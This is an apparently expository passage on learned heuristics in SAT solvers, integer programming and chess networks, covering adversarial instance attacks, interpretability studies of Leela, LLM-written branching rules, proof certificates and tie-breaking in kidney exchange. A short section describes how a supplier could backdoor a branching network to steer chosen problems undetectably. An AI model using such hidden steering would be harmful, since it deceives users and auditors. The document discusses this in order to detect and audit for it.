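The attack represents the presence of each alternative in each clause as a number between 0 and 1, instead of a yes or no. It adjusts these numbers in the direction that most increases the network's error, within a limit on the total change, and converts them back to yes or no. This requires more access than Wang and colleagues had, because the attacker must be able to calculate how the network's output responds to small changes in its input.

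Geisler and colleagues found that small changes to formulas easily fooled NeuroSAT. Training on altered formulas made such a network more robust and improved its predictions on other formulas. They point out that accuracy and robustness need not conflict here, since every altered formula has a definite right answer. A large enough network could in principle get both the original and altered formulas right.

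NeuroSAT's prediction is the network's own vote, with no proof behind it, so an altered formula that fools the network produces a wrong answer. If the network only chose branching variables for an exact solver, and could not discard options or end the search, the same formula could not make the answer wrong. It could still slow the solver and, if there is a budget, perhaps keep it from reaching an answer.

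*Promoting Generalization for Exact Combinatorial Solvers via Adversarial Instance Augmentation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to learned branching rules. Its system, AdaSolver, trains two networks together: one chooses branching variables, and the other alters the training problems by hiding some of their variables, constraints or the links between them. The altering network's reward is the increase in the branching network's loss, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original problem. In the version that learns from strong branching, the loss measures how badly the branching network predicts strong branching's choices. AdaSolver rejects altered problems that have no solution, and another network filters out those that no longer resemble the originals.

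These changes may alter the answer, unlike the changes to NeuroSAT's formulas. The solver will still find the right answer to the altered problem, and strong branching can supply the expert's choices for it.

Liu and colleagues use the altered problems mainly as a defence. They test AdaSolver on a collection of real problems and on four families of generated ones, the largest of which are about five to ten times the size of those in training. They report that it cut solving time by roughly 35% compared with SCIP's default branching rule. Using 1% of the training problems, it was also about 40% faster than the standard branching network. These results show that training on altered problems helps with unfamiliar ones, but not how the finished branching rule would fare against a newly trained adversary, the test that KataGo's defences failed. Liu and colleagues cite one earlier method for attacking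 exact solvers, but describe robust training for learned branching as largely unexplored.

Hand-written heuristics are vulnerable too. Vinyals used the published definitions of the usual SAT heuristics, without any training, to construct formulas that in effect attack them. An attacker who targets a network has no such definition to work from and must search for bad cases, as Geisler's and Liu's teams did. With either kind of heuristic, running an unguided copy of the solver alongside the guided one limits the damage to inputs that slow both.

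All of these attacks change only the problems or positions the heuristic faces. Someone who supplies a solver could instead alter the network so that it branches normally on most problems but differently on those with some chosen feature. None of these studies tests such a network, and it is unclear whether anyone has published a test of one inside a solver.

Users might notice if the altered network slowed the solver on the chosen problems. A network that steered the solver towards a particular valid schedule would be much harder to detect, because the solver might run as fast as before. In that case, a swap experiment that recorded only run times and which problems were solved would not reveal the steering.

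## Inspecting the network or replacing it with readable rules

Anyone who has a network's weights can look for hidden steering directly, without waiting for it to show up in the results. One approach is to study the calculations inside the network, and another is to replace the network with a rule short enough to read. Researchers have made the most progress with inspection in chess and with replacement in integer programming.

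### Three ways to look inside a network

Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another, and a final step turns the last list into a move or a score.

Probing tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information, such as whether a player still has both bishops. A researcher records the activations for thousands of positions and fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the answer from them. If the formula also works on new positions, the activations contain the information in a form that later layers could easily use, although they may not use it.

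Activation patching tests whether the network uses a given piece of information. The researcher runs the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, for example with one pawn missing. The researcher then reruns the original position, replacing a small part of its activations with the corresponding ones from the altered copy. If the output changes a lot, that part carried information the network used.

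The logit lens shows what the network would output if it stopped at a middle layer. It passes that layer's activations straight to the final step, skipping the layers in between.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) probes the network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. The team took many of the chess concepts they tested, including material, mobility and king safety, from the handwritten evaluation function of Stockfish 8. They added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. The network has 16,384 activations after each layer, and the team fitted a separate weighted sum of these activations for every concept and layer, at many points during training.

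A probe can succeed even if the network did not compute the concept, so the team ran two controls. They fitted the same formulas to the network's raw input, because a concept such as "both bishops" is easy to compute from the input alone. They also tried to predict random numbers, to check that the formulas could not fit just anything. Many concepts were easier to predict from the inner layers than from the input, so the network had already done part of the calculation.

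McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's overall evaluation from sets of these concepts. Early in training, material explained most of the evaluation, and king safety and mobility became important only later. This partly restores the kind of breakdown that users lost when Stockfish dropped its handwritten function. But the formulas only partly reproduced the concepts, and McGrath and colleagues stress that probing shows only correlation. The network might instead calculate something that usually accompanies king safety, and the probe would give much the same result.

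A list of human concepts also misses anything the network has learned that people don't know. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a method for extracting new concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them through example positions. All four grandmasters who studied the examples did better afterwards. With only four players this is modest evidence, but it suggests that people can learn some of these concepts.

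In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) tried to find features automatically in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Some hand-picked features seemed to track threats by rooks or the safety of pieces. A classifier that used all the features to recognise positions from the best line of play was right in only 58% of the cases it selected, while guessing would presumably be right about half the time.

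### Looking ahead without a search

Leela normally combines its network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched the search off to test whether the network looks ahead by itself. The network has 15 layers and about 100 million weights. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can patch the activations of one square at a time.

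The team used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker network does not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its output before the knight moves.

Patching the square where the third move (counting both players' moves) lands greatly lowered the probability of the correct first move. In one middle layer, the average effect was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any of the 61 squares not involved in the puzzle or the alteration was less than a third as big on a logarithmic scale.

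The team also found a place where the network carries this information back to the first move. Components called attention heads copy information between squares, using one weight for each pair of squares. In one head, zeroing a single weight often did more damage than zeroing the other 4,095 together. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect of zeroing that single weight was large enough that it would cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

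These results apply to puzzles the network solves, most of which involve a sacrifice. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

### Correct moves that the last layer overrides

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the logit lens to the same network. They first adapted the lens because Leela's network rescales its activations after every step, and a middle layer's activations do not fit the final step without the same rescaling.

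The moves read from successive layers get steadily better. In a tournament between the layers, moves read before the first layer had a rating of 351, those from the second-to-last layer 1,670, and those from the complete network 2,268. However, in many puzzles a middle layer ranks the correct move first, but the final output ranks another move above it.

Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such puzzles, using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. The same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. The network does not play the correct first move in an overridden puzzle, so Sandmann and colleagues kept only those it could finish once that move was made, meaning that it gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%.

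In 87.3% of the overridden puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network wrongly chooses a quiet move. Almost half of the solutions end in checkmate. The network also estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of the puzzles this estimate is better after the correct move than after the move it chooses.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests to check whether look-ahead fails in these positions and the middle layers are right by luck. Patching the landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect. In 61.6% of the puzzles, setting the single attention weight to zero did more damage than removing the other 4,095. In one example, zeroing that weight cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, though probes on an untrained network also did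 worse on the overridden puzzles.

The change happens late. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last step of the last layer.

To find out what outweighs the correct move, the team measured how much each layer favours concepts from Stockfish 8. They calculated how much each legal move would change a concept's score, then averaged these changes, weighted by the layer's move probabilities. For example, if a layer gives 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 20, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent's king and making threats. Late layers increasingly favoured safe play, meaning moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

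The team then changed the activations, a technique called steering. They used ordinary positions to calculate which direction in the activations most increases the preference for reducing the opponent's threats. During a puzzle, they shifted the second-to-last layer's activations in the opposite direction by half their usual size. With this shift, the network solved 71.7% of the overridden puzzles that the team had not used to choose the settings.

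On a separate collection of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before, but no longer solved 129 others. Pushes in random directions helped far less.

This shows that late preferences affect the choice, but part of the gain may come simply from making the network bolder, since puzzles reward bold moves and almost anything that encourages them should help. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no correct choice to restore. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their concepts merely stand for captures, checks and sacrifices. Those moves explained some of the effect, but three of the four safety concepts worked better than they would if that were the whole explanation. When the researchers steered at an early layer instead, about three quarters of the improvement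 on recovered puzzles still arose in the last layer, which supports the idea of an override.

A higher score on puzzles does not show that the steered network would play better in ordinary games. The last layer raises the network's rating by about 600 points, so removing it would not help.

### The same puzzles with search switched on

People normally run Leela with search, so Sandmann and colleagues tested whether search corrects these errors. They compared the normal program with one that takes its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer. The table gives the share of overridden puzzles in which each version played the correct first move.

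| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Layer before last | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

The normal network starts at zero because the team selected puzzles it gets wrong, but a search of 2,048 positions corrects nearly all of these errors. In a serious game, Leela searches far more positions than that. The last layer mainly increases the amount of search needed to find the correct move. The normal version needs 32 positions to do slightly better than the other version does with eight.

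The visit formula used earlier for KataGo gives a similar figure. Under that formula, an underrated move gets visits roughly in proportion to its probability times the square root of the search size. In these puzzles, the median probability of the correct move was 15.9% in the final output and 26.2% in the layer before. The normal version therefore needs about (26.2/15.9)² ≈ 2.7 times as much search to give the move as many visits as the version using the earlier layer.

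The last layer helps on the puzzles that the normal network solves. Without it, the program played the correct move in 76.7% of them with no search and in 98.6% when it searched eight positions.

KataGo's errors were much harder to correct. Even with ten million visits per move, it still lost most of its games to the ring attack. This is probably because KataGo's network is wrong about the positions that follow a move as well as the move itself. In these puzzles, Leela's network gives the wrong move probabilities but usually estimates the outcome correctly, so the search only has to try the right move a few times to find that it is good. Leela's rare failures fit this explanation. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training examples, it missed the solution in only 49 of the 8,648 puzzles, and in most of those the network wrongly estimated that the position after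 the solution was lost.

The same experiment shows that the training method does not itself reward the override. Leela's network learns to match how often the search visits each move. In these puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of visits on average, so training on them would have taught the network to play it. Such positions were probably too rare in training, and a preference for safety that is sensible in most games carried over to them.

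Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly how the network produces the preference for safe play. They found overridden puzzles in several Leela networks but studied the causes in only one. They also note that Stockfish's terms are only stand-ins for whatever concepts the network uses.

### Smaller networks

Leela's network has roughly 1,500 times as many weights as the standard branching network, but the smaller one is not necessarily easier to inspect. The logit lens depends on every layer storing its results in a similar form. NNUE, Stockfish's network, has one very wide layer followed by a few tiny ones, so it has no comparable series of intermediate answers to read.

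Probing and patching would work on NNUE and on a solver's network. Researchers could test, for example, whether a branching network calculates something like a pseudocost. The studies of Stockfish's and Vampire's networks described earlier, however, compare only the networks' outputs.

Chess also has an unusual advantage because players have spent centuries naming what matters in a position. Theorem proving has far fewer established names for what makes a clause useful, so a researcher probing Vampire's network would have fewer concepts to look for.

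### One-line formulas for branching

Replacing the network avoids the problem of interpreting it. *Rethinking Branching on Exact Combinatorial Optimization Solver* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first tested whether a short branching rule could work. The researchers trained networks to copy strong branching on simulated auctions, using 91 numbers about each candidate variable. Accuracy stayed about the same when a network received only a fifth of these numbers, the best of five random selections, or when it had a single layer of 16 units. Removing that layer lowered accuracy from about 43% to 39.6%. A good rule can therefore be short, but it needs more than a weighted sum, as Bayramoğlu and colleagues also found with their fitted formulas.

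Kuang and colleagues' system, Symb4CO, uses a neural network to write formulas one symbol at a time. The formulas can use the 91 inputs, four constants, addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, logarithms, exponentials and powers. Each formula's score is the share of recorded decisions in which it picks a variable that strong branching rates highest. Training makes the network more likely to write the symbols in the best formulas. The solver uses the finished formula, which fits on one line, without running the network.

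Kuang and colleagues report that these formulas, trained on ten problems per family, perform about as well as earlier networks running on graphics cards. In later work, *Towards General Algorithm Discovery for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) applies the same idea to derive branching formulas from the graph of variables and constraints, and *Deep Symbolic Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) uses it to look for formulas that choose which part of the search tree to explore next.

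### Rules written by language models

In *LLM4Branch*, a language model writes the branching rule as a short Python program. The process starts from a rule that picks variables at random. In each of 200 rounds, the model is given earlier programs and their results and writes a new program, which may use at most ten of the 91 inputs. A separate procedure adjusts the program's numerical weights by running the solver on four problems and counting nodes. The whole process uses eight training problems, takes six to ten hours and costs about $0.20 in language-model fees.

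LLM4Branch compared its rules with Symb4CO's formulas, the standard network and SCIP's default rule. The table gives mean solving times in seconds on the largest problems and, in brackets, how many out of 80 were solved within an hour.

| Branching rule | Set covering | Auctions | Facility location | Independent set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP's default | 983 (60) | 222 (80) | 675 (80) | 2,344 (27) |
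| Standard network, graphics card | 847 (63) | 199 (80) | 609 (80) | 2,757 (15) |
| Symb4CO formula | 1,086 (59) | 303 (78) | 591 (80) | 3,451 (2) |
| LLM4Branch program | 953 (61) | 245 (79) | 512 (80) | 1,512 (39) |

The Python programs beat the network on facility location and independent set, and the network was faster on the other two families. Symb4CO's formulas did much worse in this test than in the original report, especially on independent set. The LLM4Branch team was promoting its own method and may have spent less effort on Symb4CO. Bayramoğlu and colleagues also found that the network is weak on large independent-set problems, so that result is better established.

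Some of the difference in performance comes from what each rule learned to do rather than from its form. Symb4CO and the network learned to copy strong branching, while LLM4Branch selects rules that keep the search tree small. On small independent-set problems, the LLM4Branch program picked the same variable as strong branching only 24.7% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the network. Selecting programs for agreement with strong branching instead raised agreement to 39.4%, but increased the solving time from 10.9 to 45.2 seconds.

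*MILP-Evo* (2026) automates the design of rules for choosing both cuts and branching variables. *BiFE* (2026) uses language models to find branching rules that run on ordinary processors.

Language models can also write heuristics for planning, where a program searches for a series of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models to write several Python functions for each type of planning problem, each estimating how far a situation is from the goal, and kept the one that worked best on training problems. With these functions, a simple planner solved many more new problems than it did with the best general-purpose heuristics and was competitive with the strongest learned heuristics. A bad estimate cannot produce an invalid plan, but the plan is not guaranteed to be short.

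### Adding points in geometry proofs

Geometry proving is an example of how a simple rule can change the assessment of a network years after a swap experiment. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program, has a deduction engine that uses fixed rules to derive every fact it can from a diagram. Often a proof also needs a point that isn't in the diagram. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, one can add the midpoint of the third side and connect it to the opposite corner, which splits the triangle into two matching halves. A language model suggests such points, and the engine tries again. As in other sound searches, a bad suggestion wastes time but can't make a proof wrong.

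*Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the program on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The engine alone solved 14. It solved 18 with handwritten rules for adding points and 25 with the trained language model, which has about 150 million weights. With the language model and less than 2% of the usual search budget, the program still solved 21, so the network's advantage over the handwritten rules did not depend on a huge search.

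Other programs have since closed this gap without a network. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) combined a similar deduction engine with Wu's method, which turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. The combination, which changed the rules of deduction but not the choice of points, solved 21 of the 30 problems on a laptop.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* that adding points at random was enough to reach the level of a silver medallist. With handwritten rules for choosing points, their program solved 28 problems, three more than AlphaGeometry, and ran entirely on ordinary processors.

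The original experiment correctly measured what the language model added to that program. It did not show that solving these problems required a network, because the handwritten rules in the comparison were much weaker than such rules can be. The later results do not settle how much a network could add to the best rules, because the programs differ in more than how they choose points, and 30 well-known problems are a small test that developers can tune for. A cleaner comparison would run the network, the handwritten rules and random choice in the same engine with the same time limit.

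### What a reader can predict from a short rule

The branching programs that LLM4Branch wrote for auctions can be read term by term. One recurring term is 4f(1 − f), where f is the fractional part of the variable's value. Bayramoğlu and colleagues' fitted formulas contain the same product. Two other terms use the variable's upward and downward pseudocosts, u and d, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One is their sum, u + d, and the other, 1 − |u − d|, scores variables higher when their two pseudocosts are similar.

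A reader can work out what these do together. If the rule gives them equal weight, they add up to

u + d + 1 − |u − d| = 1 + 2 × min(u, d).

The rule then depends only on the smaller of the two pseudocosts, which isn't obvious from any single line of the program. A reader can also check the program's history. In round 80, the language model introduced the term 1 − 4(f − 0.5)², and in round 135 it "simplified" this to 4f(1 − f). Multiplying out the first expression gives the second, so the edit didn't change how the solver treats f. No one could do this kind of algebra with the standard network's 64,000 weights.

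Predicting how the rule will perform is harder. In Balcan and colleagues' simulated auctions, a rule that considered only the smaller change in the bound produced trees about twice as large as the best weighting did. The LLM4Branch program for auctions uses a similar formula, yet it was 39% faster than SCIP's default on medium-sized problems. The two rules differ in details that can matter a great deal, such as whether they use past averages or trial splits.

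LLM4Branch also tested each program on small problems from the three families it was not written for. Of the 12 combinations of program and family, six were faster than SCIP's default and six were slower. The program written for facility location took 70 seconds on independent-set problems, compared with 24 for the default and 11 for the program written for those problems. The programs are short and have explanatory comments, but the researchers still had to run the solver to learn which would transfer.

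The rule in Balcan and colleagues' theorem is a more extreme case. It is very easy to read and has only one adjustable number, yet a tiny change in that number can make the search tree exponentially larger. The number affects the solver's choices, and each choice changes the problems the solver faces next.

A supplier has fewer places to hide unwanted behaviour in a short rule than in a network, whose weights would not obviously reveal it. A program with ten inputs can respond only to what those inputs reflect, and a reader can check the code for suspicious exceptions. But even the person who wrote an innocent-looking formula would have to run the solver to find out which of several equally good crew schedules it will return.

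## What certificates and reruns can tell an auditor

Someone who receives only a solver's answers can't inspect its network or branching rule, but they can check a solution, such as a filled Sudoku grid, against the constraints. An answer such as "there is no solution" or "there is no better solution" gives them nothing to check, so some solvers also write a certificate for these answers that a separate program can check.

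### What a certificate records

**Unsatisfiable formulas.** The annual contest for SAT solvers has required certificates in its unsatisfiable tracks since 2013, according to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT*. The usual format, DRAT, lists the clauses that the solver derived, in order, and ends with the empty clause. A newer format, LRAT, adds a hint to each step, naming the earlier clauses that justify it. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example that uses the same four contradictory clauses as the 22-variable formula:

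1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b
5. a (hint: 1, 2)
6. the empty clause (hint: 5, 3, 4)

The first four lines are the formula, and the last two are the certificate. To check line 5, the checker assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which contradicts clause 2, so a must be true. For line 6, clause 5 makes a true and clause 3 then forces b to be true, which makes clause 4 false. Without the hints, the checker would have to search for the clauses it needs.

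A certificate doesn't list guesses, so a clause-learning solver could write these two lines whether it began with variable a or first guessed values for all 20 unrelated variables. Some tools also delete steps that the final contradiction doesn't need, including the widely used checker DRAT-trim, as *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) describes. A long, badly guided search can therefore leave a short certificate.

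*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a new mode in which SCIP solves integer programs without rounding errors and can write a certificate in the VIPR format. The certificate contains the problem, the best solution, the claimed bounds and a derivation of those bounds. The derivation may add up multiples of known constraints, round a bound to a whole number, or combine the results of two cases that cover every possibility.

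The two-variable problem used earlier to explain strong branching shows how this works. Its constraints are x + 2y ≤ 10 and 5x + 2y ≤ 20, and the best solution, x = 2 and y = 4, gives 13x + 8y = 58. A certificate has to show that no whole-number solution gives more:

| Case | Constraints added together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 2 | 4 × (x + 2y ≤ 10) and 9 × (x ≤ 2) | 13x + 8y ≤ 58 |
| x ≥ 3 and y ≤ 2 | 2.6 × (5x + 2y ≤ 20) and 2.8 × (y ≤ 2) | 13x + 8y ≤ 57.6 |
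| x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 3 | (5x + 2y ≤ 20), 5 × (−x ≤ −3) and 2 × (−y ≤ −3) | 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible |

The checker repeats the additions and confirms that the three cases cover all whole numbers. From this certificate, an auditor can see how the solver split the problem, but not which other variables it could have split on or the scores that decided the choice.

**First-order proofs.** In *Lean on Vampire Proofs (Short Paper)*, Bodingbauer, Hajdu and colleagues (2026) translate each step of a Vampire proof into a small theorem for Lean, a proof assistant with a small trusted core. Vampire also supplies the terms it substituted for variables, so Lean doesn't have to find them. In their example, Vampire proves that if every element of a group is its own inverse, the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The simplified proof has 15 lines, numbered between 1 and 250. Most of the missing numbers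 presumably belong to clauses that the proof didn't use, and an auditor would need those clauses to judge how well the heuristic guided the search.

### What certificates cost

SAT certificates are now fairly quick to check. Philipp's checker, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, handled certificates of up to 4.6 GB on a laptop and matched the fastest unverified checker. Storage is a greater problem. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2026) report in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that the largest certificates at recent competitions approach a terabyte. In the worst case, a certificate's size grows exponentially with the formula unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal.

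Ordinary certificates can be much smaller. In *The Refutation Gap*, Pandey (2026) certified 121 results about the smallest possible circuits for certain calculations. Ten followed from a simple counting argument, and the other 111 needed a SAT certificate. The median certificate was 1.1 MB, and checking took 1.9 times as long as solving. The largest was 301 MB and took 440 seconds to check.

For optimisation problems, writing a certificate often takes much less time than checking it. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) studies a solver that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Writing certificates added 19% to its median running time, but a tenth of the problems took more than 4.61 times as long. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025), writing certificates added a median of 10.7%, while checking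 them took almost six times as long as solving.

Writing and checking SCIP's certificates takes no longer than solving the problem, but the certificates require SCIP's exact mode, which took about ten times as long as the default mode on average, partly because it lacks many of the default mode's features. Of 350 runs that at least one tested version finished within two hours, the exact mode finished 161 and the default mode 342.

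The order of the search can affect a certificate's size. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) describes a proof for which a single SCIP run would produce a certificate larger than a terabyte. The researchers divided the problem into 38 parts and obtained certificates totalling 14 GB, which a checker verified in 1,970 seconds of processor time.

In *Case Study*, Petković Komel, Rawson and Suda (2025) made Vampire write first-order proofs for Dedukti, another small checker. This added 24.5% to the work on average, though three problems needed nearly 100 times as much work. The median proof took 0.006 seconds to check and the slowest took 43 minutes. With Bodingbauer and colleagues' Lean translation, 3,785 of 3,860 proofs passed for problems already in clause form, and 3,296 of 3,897 passed for the others. Most of the proofs that didn't pass exceeded Lean's five-minute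 limit.

### What the user still has to trust

Certificates catch wrong answers. The hitting-set researchers found that Gurobi wrongly claimed an optimal solution nine times on four problems, and that SCIP's exact mode gave four wrong results. Philipp found errors in five solvers and three checkers, including DRAT-trim, that could let false answers through. None of these errors involved a learned heuristic, but a certificate in exact arithmetic would also catch a wrong answer caused by a learned component, such as the one that chooses how Xpress scales a problem.

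Most certificates cover only part of the work. SCIP simplifies a problem before the search begins, and its certificate starts from the simplified version. The set-theory certificates cover the 38 parts but not the argument that those parts make up the whole problem. In Petković Komel and colleagues' version, Dedukti accepts some of Vampire's steps with only a warning.

SCIP's exact mode also runs only components that developers have marked as safe, and in version 10 they have marked only one branching rule, the default. Anyone who wants certificates for a learned rule must first adapt the rule to this mode.

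A certificate also applies only to the mathematical problem that the solver received. *RPX* (2026), which describes certificates for reformulated integer programs, notes that someone must separately check whether the mathematical model matches the problem as stated in words. If the model for a crew schedule omits a rule about rest periods, the solver can produce an illegal schedule with a valid certificate.

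### Answers that never came

SAT Competition's *Output Format* requires a solver to report "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or "unknown". "Satisfiable" comes with a solution, and "unsatisfiable" comes with a certificate. "Unknown", which a solver reports when it runs out of time, comes with neither.

Suppose an engineer checks 1,000 circuit designs for a fault, and the solver certifies 960 as safe and reports "unknown" for the other 40. With another heuristic, it might certify some of those 40 and time out on others. All the certificates would pass in both cases. If the engineer discards the unknown results, the heuristic in effect determines which designs go unexamined.

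Average running times can hide this too. The SAT Competition counts an unsolved problem as twice the time limit when it calculates a solver's average. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, a solver that finishes 90 of 100 problems in 100 seconds each and fails on the other ten has an average of 1,090 seconds. A solver that finishes all 100 in 1,090 seconds each has the same average, even though it solves ten more problems.

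A time limit can also make problems look harder than they are. Pandey nearly reported that four of the 121 circuit results could not be certified, because they had exceeded the time limit. Without the limit, all four passed in 333 to 440 seconds. The program had cut one off after 123 seconds instead of the intended 150, because the limit for each problem silently shrank when little of the total time remained. In another of Pandey's checks, a fast method returned "unknown" on one of five circuits after two minutes, while a slower method settled all five in under five seconds each.

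### Who receives a kidney

A certificate of optimality shows that no better answer exists, but it doesn't explain why the solver returned one of several equally good answers. Kidney exchange shows how much that choice can matter. Many patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate a kidney but medically incompatible. An exchange programme matches these pairs so that each patient receives a kidney from another patient's donor, usually in swaps of two or three pairs. Some programmes also arrange chains that begin with a donor who has no particular patient in mind.

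Suppose that in a kidney exchange, one patient-donor pair can swap with either of two others, and no other exchange is possible. Both plans give two transplants, and a certificate can prove that three are impossible. The first pair's patient receives a kidney either way, but the solver's choice decides which of the other two patients does. Exchange programmes use integer programming to choose plans. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) write in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* that the choice among tied plans is left to the "whims of solvers".

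These arbitrary choices can be consistent. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) describes a school with three free places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will enrol only together. The school can fill its places with the three single applicants or with the twins and any one of the others. With default settings, the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX always picked the three single applicants, whatever the order of the variables. A lottery that picks the three single applicants 40% of the time and each of the other options 20% of the time would give every applicant a 60% chance.

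Demeulemeester and colleagues then counted how many patients such ties affect in simulated kidney exchanges, using data based on the US population. A tie affects a patient who receives a kidney in some optimal plans but not in others. The averages over 50 simulated exchanges of each size were:

| Patient-donor pairs | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients affected by ties | 1.5 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 14.0 | 17.4 | 27.5 | 29.5 |

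To find these patients, the program fixes whether a given patient takes part and tests whether an equally good plan still exists. For 70 pairs, this took about a second in total, compared with 0.03 seconds to find one optimal plan. The result doesn't depend on the solver's heuristic, so it limits how much any heuristic, learned or not, can affect who is selected. For the other 40 or so patients, every correct solver gives the same answer about whether they take part.

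To measure how the choice turns out in practice, Chang and colleagues built 25 test exchanges from the records of a US programme, each with 200 pairs and ten donors without a patient, and ran an ordinary solver 300 times on each. The solver's results varied slightly between runs, but it almost always left out some patients whom an equally good plan would have included. A lottery designed to help the patients with the lowest chances of selection gave them a 1-in-5 chance. Neither team tested a learned branching rule, which could favour different patients from an ordinary solver.

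### Ways to break the ties

Chang and colleagues' lottery maximizes the lowest chance of a transplant that any patient has, then the second lowest, and so on. Finding it took about ten seconds per exchange on a laptop. The number of transplants stays the same, because the lottery draws only from optimal plans.

A simpler remedy is to shuffle the variables and constraints before each run. In Chang and colleagues' tests, this did nearly as well as the lottery. They also simulated a kidney exchange that finds new matches every month. Patients who received a kidney waited an average of 3.71 months with the ordinary solver, 3.53 with shuffling and 3.52 with the lottery. The number of transplants was almost the same in all three cases.

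Demeulemeester and colleagues got much worse results from reordering the variables. In almost all of their exchanges with 70 pairs, the unluckiest affected patient had less than 5% of the chance that the best lottery could give. The two teams used different data and formulations. Shuffling still doesn't guarantee fairness, because the average wait can improve while a few patients have almost no chance.

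Another method goes through the patients in random order and gives each a place if some optimal plan still allows it. In every exchange that Demeulemeester and colleagues tested, the affected patient least likely to get a place had at least 40% of the best possible chance. The method took 0.05 seconds with 70 pairs, once the program had identified the affected patients.

This method also removes the solver's influence over who takes part. Once the order is fixed, only one set of patients satisfies the rule, so every correct solver must select the same patients, whatever its heuristic. If the programme publishes the order, an auditor can repeat the calculation. The solver may still decide whose kidney each patient receives.

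A programme can also change what counts as the best plan. US programmes weight exchanges differently, for example to favour patients who have waited a long time, and plans with different total weights no longer tie. *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation* (Zhang, Dai and Li, 2025) proposes a constraint that prevents race or gender from affecting the chance of a match among patients who are equally hard to match for medical reasons. This constraint controls how groups are treated, but several plans that satisfy it may still tie.

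### The same effect in SAT solvers

The formula "a or b or c" has seven solutions. A solver that tries "false" first sets a and b to false, which forces c to be true. A solver that tries "true" first makes all three true. MiniSat tries "false" first by default, and CaDiCaL tries "true". If each variable means that a certain nurse works tonight, the first solver schedules one nurse and the second schedules three, although both rosters satisfy the formula.

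Norvig's 13 different solutions to one Sudoku arose the same way. All of these solvers use ordinary heuristics. A network that predicts a value for each variable, like Tönshoff and Grohe's, influences the choice in the same way and can steer the solver toward a different value for every variable. Its effect on which solution the solver returns is still unclear.

### An audit by rerunning the program

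A user who can run the solver and change its settings can test for all of these effects:

1. **Log the choice points.** For each one, record the available options, their scores and the pick, along with the random seed and the version of the network.
2. **Rerun with new seeds and the same heuristic.** This shows how much the results vary by chance.
3. **Rerun with another heuristic,** such as the solver's default, using the same problems, seeds and budget.
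4. **Compare answers, timeouts and selections separately.** If one run proves that a solution exists and another proves that none does, the program has an error. If one run gives an answer and the other times out, the heuristic or chance has changed the coverage. If both runs return valid solutions that differ, the auditor should compare who or what each one selects.
5. **Rerun the timeouts with a larger budget,** and report any that remain instead of leaving them out.

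The runs with new seeds provide the baseline, as they do for solving times. Suppose a new heuristic changes the crew schedule on 30 of 100 problems. The heuristic may have had no effect if a new seed alone changes the schedule on 28, but it almost certainly had one if a new seed changes the schedule on only two.

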